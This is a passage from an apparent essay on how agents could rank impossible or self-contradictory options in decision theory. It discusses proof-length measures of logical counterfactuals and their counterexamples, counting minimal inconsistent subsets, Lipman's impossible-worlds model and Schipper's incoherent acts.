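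Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* uses proof length only to limit how far a program searches. Scott Garrabrant used it to compare consequences, conjecturing that X is a genuine consequence of A if "if A then X" has a much shorter proof than "if A then not X".

Sam Eisenstat refuted this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He used his problem about a risk that pays off only if arithmetic is consistent, which the agent takes only if it can prove that the risk pays 10. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n steps, both "if I take the risk, I get 0" and "if I take the risk, I get 10" are provable. The first is wrong, but the length of its proof grows only like the logarithm of n. The proof of the second, which is right, must be longer than n, because the agent would take the risk if it found that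 proof. A large enough n therefore makes the wrong statement's proof shorter by any margin.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries a more careful measure. It starts from a theory that includes the supposition, and gives each statement X a value between 0 and 1:

value of X = (length of the shortest proof of not-X) / (length of the shortest proof of X + length of the shortest proof of not-X).

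For example, suppose the theory of taking the $5 contains a contradiction that takes 10 lines to prove, after which any statement follows in one more line. Suppose also that "I end up with $5" takes 2 lines to prove and "I do not end up with a million dollars" takes 3.

| Statement | Shortest proof | Shortest proof of its denial | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I end up with $5 | 2 lines | 11 lines | 11/13 = 0.85 |
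| I end up with a million dollars | 11 lines | 3 lines | 3/14 = 0.21 |

The sensible statement gets the higher value even though the theory implies both. The length of the shortest contradiction also limits how definite the answers can be. If it is N lines long, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2), which here means between 0.08 and 0.92. The post presents this as an attractive feature, since a mathematician can say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the refutation is so long, but almost nothing about what it would be like if 1 + 1 were 3.

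The same limit makes the values dangerous as probabilities. If the agent multiplied each payoff by its value, the million dollars would contribute over $200,000 to the worth of a $5 note. Even the lowest permitted value, 1/12, would contribute over $83,000. Explosion has come back in a weaker form, since every absurd outcome keeps some weight and the agent can always imagine a more lucrative one. (The post offers the measure for judging an agent from outside and makes no claim about an agent that chooses by it.)

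The measure handles Eisenstat's problem if we add the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. From that axiom and "the agent takes the risk", there is a very short proof that the agent gets 10. A proof that it gets 0 would have to go through Gödel's second theorem, which takes longer. But this success depends on which theorems we start with. Mathematicians usually add important theorems to their starting points, and a reader pointed out that the contradiction would be much easier to spot if Gödel's theorem were already included. Adding a true theorem could therefore change the ranking even though the problem stays the same.

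Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a variant that assumes arithmetic proves only truths. Let X be a statement of arithmetic that has neither a short proof nor a short disproof. The agent can have 5 for certain, or take a risk that pays 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false. It takes the risk only if it finds a short proof that the risk pays 10, so it takes the 5. Suppose that it takes the risk instead. Then it must have found such a proof, and whatever arithmetic proves is true, so the risk pays 10. This argument is only a few lines long and works even if X is false. One reader found the conclusion acceptable at first, then noticed that reaching it requires reasoning backward from the act to the mathematics behind it, as in the first counterexample.

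Spurious proofs, like the one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cause the same problem. They can be shorter than the genuine proof, and a ranking that gives more weight to short proofs then favors them.

Proof length also depends on the proof system. A system that has explosion as a basic rule needs one line where others need three. Even within a single system, the shortest proof of a theorem is usually extremely hard to find, as Wolfram Science's *Proof lengths in logic* notes. In *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability*, Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues search for the shortest proofs in one system, resolution, because the programs that normally produce resolution proofs do not guarantee that they are close to the shortest.

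One could answer that an agent should measure length by its own way of searching. This would explain why mathematicians reasoned sensibly in naive set theory before Russell found his paradox. The contradiction takes only a few lines to derive, but nobody's reasoning was leading to it. The ranking would then differ between agents, which may accurately describe how people think but is less useful for judging whether an agent chose well.

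### Making the values independent of wording

*Counterfactual Induction* builds a market like that of a logical inductor, but based on proof lengths. It first considers valuing a statement by how much adding it to the theory shortens the proof of a contradiction. If the proof takes 100 lines without "I end up with a million dollars" and 10 lines with it, that statement is worth 0.1. But neither "it will rain tomorrow" nor its denial shortens the proof, so both would be worth 1. The post therefore requires that the values of a statement and its denial add up to 1, and that two statements have the same value if they can be shown to be equivalent using only "not", "and" and "or".

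The resulting values are not probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of four events will happen, and that each event, each pair and each group of three has a value of 1/2. The four statements of the form "it will be one of these three" then have values that add up to 2, but their probabilities would have to add up to 3, because each event appears in three of the statements. If a market used these values as prices for bets that each paid 1 when the statement was true, a trader could buy all four bets and always make a profit of 1.

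An agent that used such values could, like Hedden's agent, change its opinion of an act when it grouped the possibilities differently. A more immediate problem is that the method does not apply to a theory whose contradiction one can find using only "not", "and" and "or". If the agent believes outright that it will take the $10 and that it may take only one note, its theory of taking the $5 is of this kind.

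### Counting contradictions

One common way to measure how much inconsistency a set of statements contains is to count its *minimal inconsistent subsets*, the inconsistent subsets that become consistent if any single member is removed. The set {p, not-p, q} has one, {p, not-p}. The set {p, not-p, q, not-q} has two, {p, not-p} and {q, not-q}. Under explosion both sets entail every statement, but by this measure the second is more inconsistent.

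The count depends on how we write the statements. If we join the last four into two, "p and q" and "not-p and not-q", only one minimal inconsistent subset is left, although their combined content is the same.

The count also has no connection with payoffs. Consider the statements "I take the $5", "I take the $10" and "I take only one note". All three together are inconsistent, but any two are consistent, so the count for taking the $5 is one. The theory of setting fire to both notes also has a count of one if the agent believes that it will take the $10 and that it cannot both burn the notes and take the $10. Suppose that Ann and Bill, whom the agent considers infallible, each predict that it will take the $10. Each prediction conflicts with taking the $5 independently of the agent's own belief, so the count for the $5 rises to three, although the note is still worth $5. The agent has better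 evidence about what it will do, which is no reason to think less of taking the $5.

A belief that appears in none of the minimal inconsistent subsets plays no part in the conflict. "This note is worth $5" is such a belief, but the agent can't conclude from it alone that it would end up with $5. It also needs "I take the $5", which belongs to every one of these subsets. The agent therefore has to decide to keep that statement and drop something else, and counting the subsets doesn't determine what to drop.

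### Impossible worlds derived from choices

Economists have started instead with an agent's choices. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose it contains $200.

Standard theory describes uncertainty with *states*, which are complete and consistent descriptions of how things might be. The box contains $200 in all of them, because no consistent description gets the digit wrong. So the theory cannot distinguish the box from a certain $200, and predicts that everyone will choose the box over the $100. A real person may well prefer the $100. To describe her, we need a state where the digit is 1, which is an impossible world. If she cares only about the average payoff and gives this world a probability of q,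 the box is worth 200(1 − q) dollars to her. If she takes the $100, q must be at least 0.5.

Lipman sees three objections to adding every impossible world to the theory. First, the agent must have preferences among all *acts*, which are functions that assign an outcome to each state. Bets on the first 10,000 digits would require at least 100,000 states, so an agent introduced to model imperfect reasoning would have to compare vastly more acts than a perfect reasoner. Second, some of the added worlds would be hard to justify, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200. Third, Savage's axioms would require sensible preferences given nonsensical information, but nobody knows what to prefer on learning that envelope *a* contains $10 more than *b*, *b* $10 more than *c*, and *c* $10 more than *a*.

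Lipman therefore starts with the possible states only, and with the agent's preferences after it receives various pieces of consistent information. If two pieces of information are logically equivalent but the agent reacts to them differently, he adds an impossible world where one is true and the other is not. He needs two axioms:

- Given any information, some utility function represents the agent's preferences, so they do not run in a circle.
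- The agent's recognition of what follows from what is orderly. Say that I *tells* the agent J if J really follows from I, and the agent has the same preferences after learning I alone as after learning both. If I tells it J and J tells it K, then I must tell it K. And I must tell it several things together exactly if it tells it each of them.

Lipman's second axiom, which he calls "consistency", concerns the agent's reactions rather than contradictions among statements. He proves that, with one further mild assumption, an agent that satisfies both axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility over a set of states that includes impossible worlds.

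The second axiom is more demanding than it looks. Lipman acknowledges that his model excludes agents who have just enough time to deduce J from I, or K from J, but not K from I. It also seems to exclude agents with fragmented beliefs, who can draw each of two conclusions without combining them.

An agent's preferences do not settle which impossible worlds to add, but they narrow the choice if the agent always recognizes when a single statement implies another. One can then build all the impossible worlds from possible ones. For example, if it is cold and raining in one world and cold and dry in another, keeping only what they have in common gives a world where it is cold, but neither raining nor dry. Combining everything that is true in either gives a world where it is cold, raining and dry. Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom used both kinds of world to study inconsistency in 1979. In another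 paper, Lipman gives conditions under which an agent's preferences reveal a version of Rescher and Brandom's logic.

Lipman shows that the impossible worlds in this model can also represent an agent that recognizes every logical equivalence but violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome two acts share should not affect which one the agent prefers. The impossible worlds therefore need not reflect any failure of logic. Like utilities, they are a way of describing the agent's preferences.

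This makes the model less useful to an agent that is still deciding. Lipman starts with the ranking of options and derives the impossible worlds from it. Somebody who takes the $100 satisfies his axioms as well as somebody who takes the box, so she cannot learn from the axioms that the box is better. Lipman also considers only consistent information. The agent that knows it will take the $10 and supposes that it takes the $5 is closer to the person with the three envelopes.

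### Acts that a state rules out

Standard decision theory may already require agents to rank impossibilities. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, takes seriously the idea that a state should specify what every available action would bring. If you can own a firm or not, and either choice may bring you $100 or nothing, there are four states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
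|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Do not own the firm | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| "$100 whatever happens" | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The last row is an act in the theory's sense, because it assigns an outcome to each state. But in state 4, no action gets you $100. Schipper calls such an act *incoherent*. With two possible outcomes in each of four states, there are 16 acts. Only four are coherent, because a coherent act must pay $100 in state 1 and nothing in state 4. Every act that pays the same in all states is therefore incoherent. This is awkward because theorists use these acts to measure people's attitudes to risk. Adding more actions or outcomes doesn't help, since this also adds more states.

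Robert Aumann raised the problem in a 1971 letter to Savage, with the example of an act that gives you sunshine if it rains and rain otherwise. Savage answered that this was fanciful but not nonsense, and that he was prepared to live with such acts "until something better comes along". Schipper thinks nothing better has come along, and finds all three available remedies unsatisfactory.

One could keep only the states where every outcome is available through some action, here states 2 and 3. All acts are then coherent, but the theorist has declared the other states impossible without any evidence that the agent agrees. Schipper illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Bet A pays $100 on red, B on green, C on red or blue, and D on green or blue. Many people prefer A to B and D to C, and no probabilities for the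 three colors can explain both preferences. But suppose that someone expects 30 balls of each color and also suspects that the urn contains one brown ball, on which A and D pay. The four bets are then worth about $34, $33, $66 and $67, so both preferences maximize expected value, although a theorist who left out the brown ball would call them irrational.

The theorist could instead keep all the states and drop the incoherent acts. The remaining acts all pay the same in state 1, and likewise in state 4, so choices among them can't reveal how probable the agent thinks these states are. This is harmless if the agent maximizes expected utility, but not if it considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value. Schipper constructs two options that both lose $36 in a third state. When that state is included, their lowest expected values are 24 and 20, so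 the agent chooses the first option. Removing the state changes these values to 44 and 48, so the agent chooses the second.

The last remedy is to accept incoherent acts. People sign contracts that contradict themselves, and this is one reason contract disputes end up in court. But Schipper does not see how an experimenter could offer incoherent acts or interpret the choices people made. He suggests that impossible worlds might help describe such acts.

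An agent can rank impossible options without ranking theories, as Savage's theory does with incoherent acts. In his theory, receiving $100 in state 4 has the same utility as receiving $100 in any other state, even though that outcome conflicts with state 4. Explosion never arises, because the agent looks up the outcome in a table and deduces nothing from the conflict. One could treat the $5 note the same way, by entering "$5" next to it in a table and ignoring the agent's knowledge that it won't take the note. But whoever fills in the table must already know what taking the note would bring.

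### What a usable ranking must do

A ranking that an agent could use would have to meet at least three conditions. It should lead the agent to take the $10 rather than the $5, even if the agent is certain that it will take the $5. It should avoid explosion, so that a contradiction about the agent's choice does not yield conclusions about cheese or millions of dollars. And it should not depend on wording, since describing an option differently does not change its worth.

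If adding a consequence to a theory never changes its rank, then all inconsistent theories must have the same rank, since they are logically equivalent. The same holds even if the condition covers only *obvious* consequences. Each step in deriving a statement from a contradiction is obvious, so adding obvious consequences one at a time to the theory of taking the $5 can eventually produce everything in the theory of burning the notes. The reverse is also true, so both theories can be expanded into the same set of statements. If no step changes the rank, the two theories must have the same rank.

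So any useful ranking must reject or penalize some obvious logical step. Impossible worlds can break any rule of logic, so a contradiction can be true in one without every statement being true there. Rankings by proof length add a small penalty for each step, so conclusions that take many steps count for less. A count of minimal inconsistent subsets uses the statements exactly as written.

| Proposal | Takes the $10 | Avoids explosion | Independent of wording |
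|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of impossible worlds | If the notes keep their values in the nearest worlds | Yes | Only for possible suppositions, given Nolan's condition |
| Proof length | Not if a misleading proof is shorter | In part | No |
| Counting contradictions | Does not value options | Yes | No |
| Lipman's model | Fits agents that do and agents that do not | Yes | No, by design |
| Table of payoffs, including incoherent acts | If the table is right | Yes | Depends on how one describes the states |

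Dependence on wording is easier to excuse in a theory that describes people than in a rule that is supposed to identify the better option. Lipman allows it because he wants to describe people who react differently to equivalent descriptions. But if a ranking by proof length puts the $10 first until someone adds a true theorem to the axioms, and the $5 first afterwards, at least one of the two rankings is wrong.

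On a subjective theory of counterfactuals, an agent learns what to expect from its options, so it does not need a ranking of theories. But it still has to decide what each option is an example of. It has plenty of experience with options described as "a $5 note", but none with options described as "an option that I am certain I will not take".
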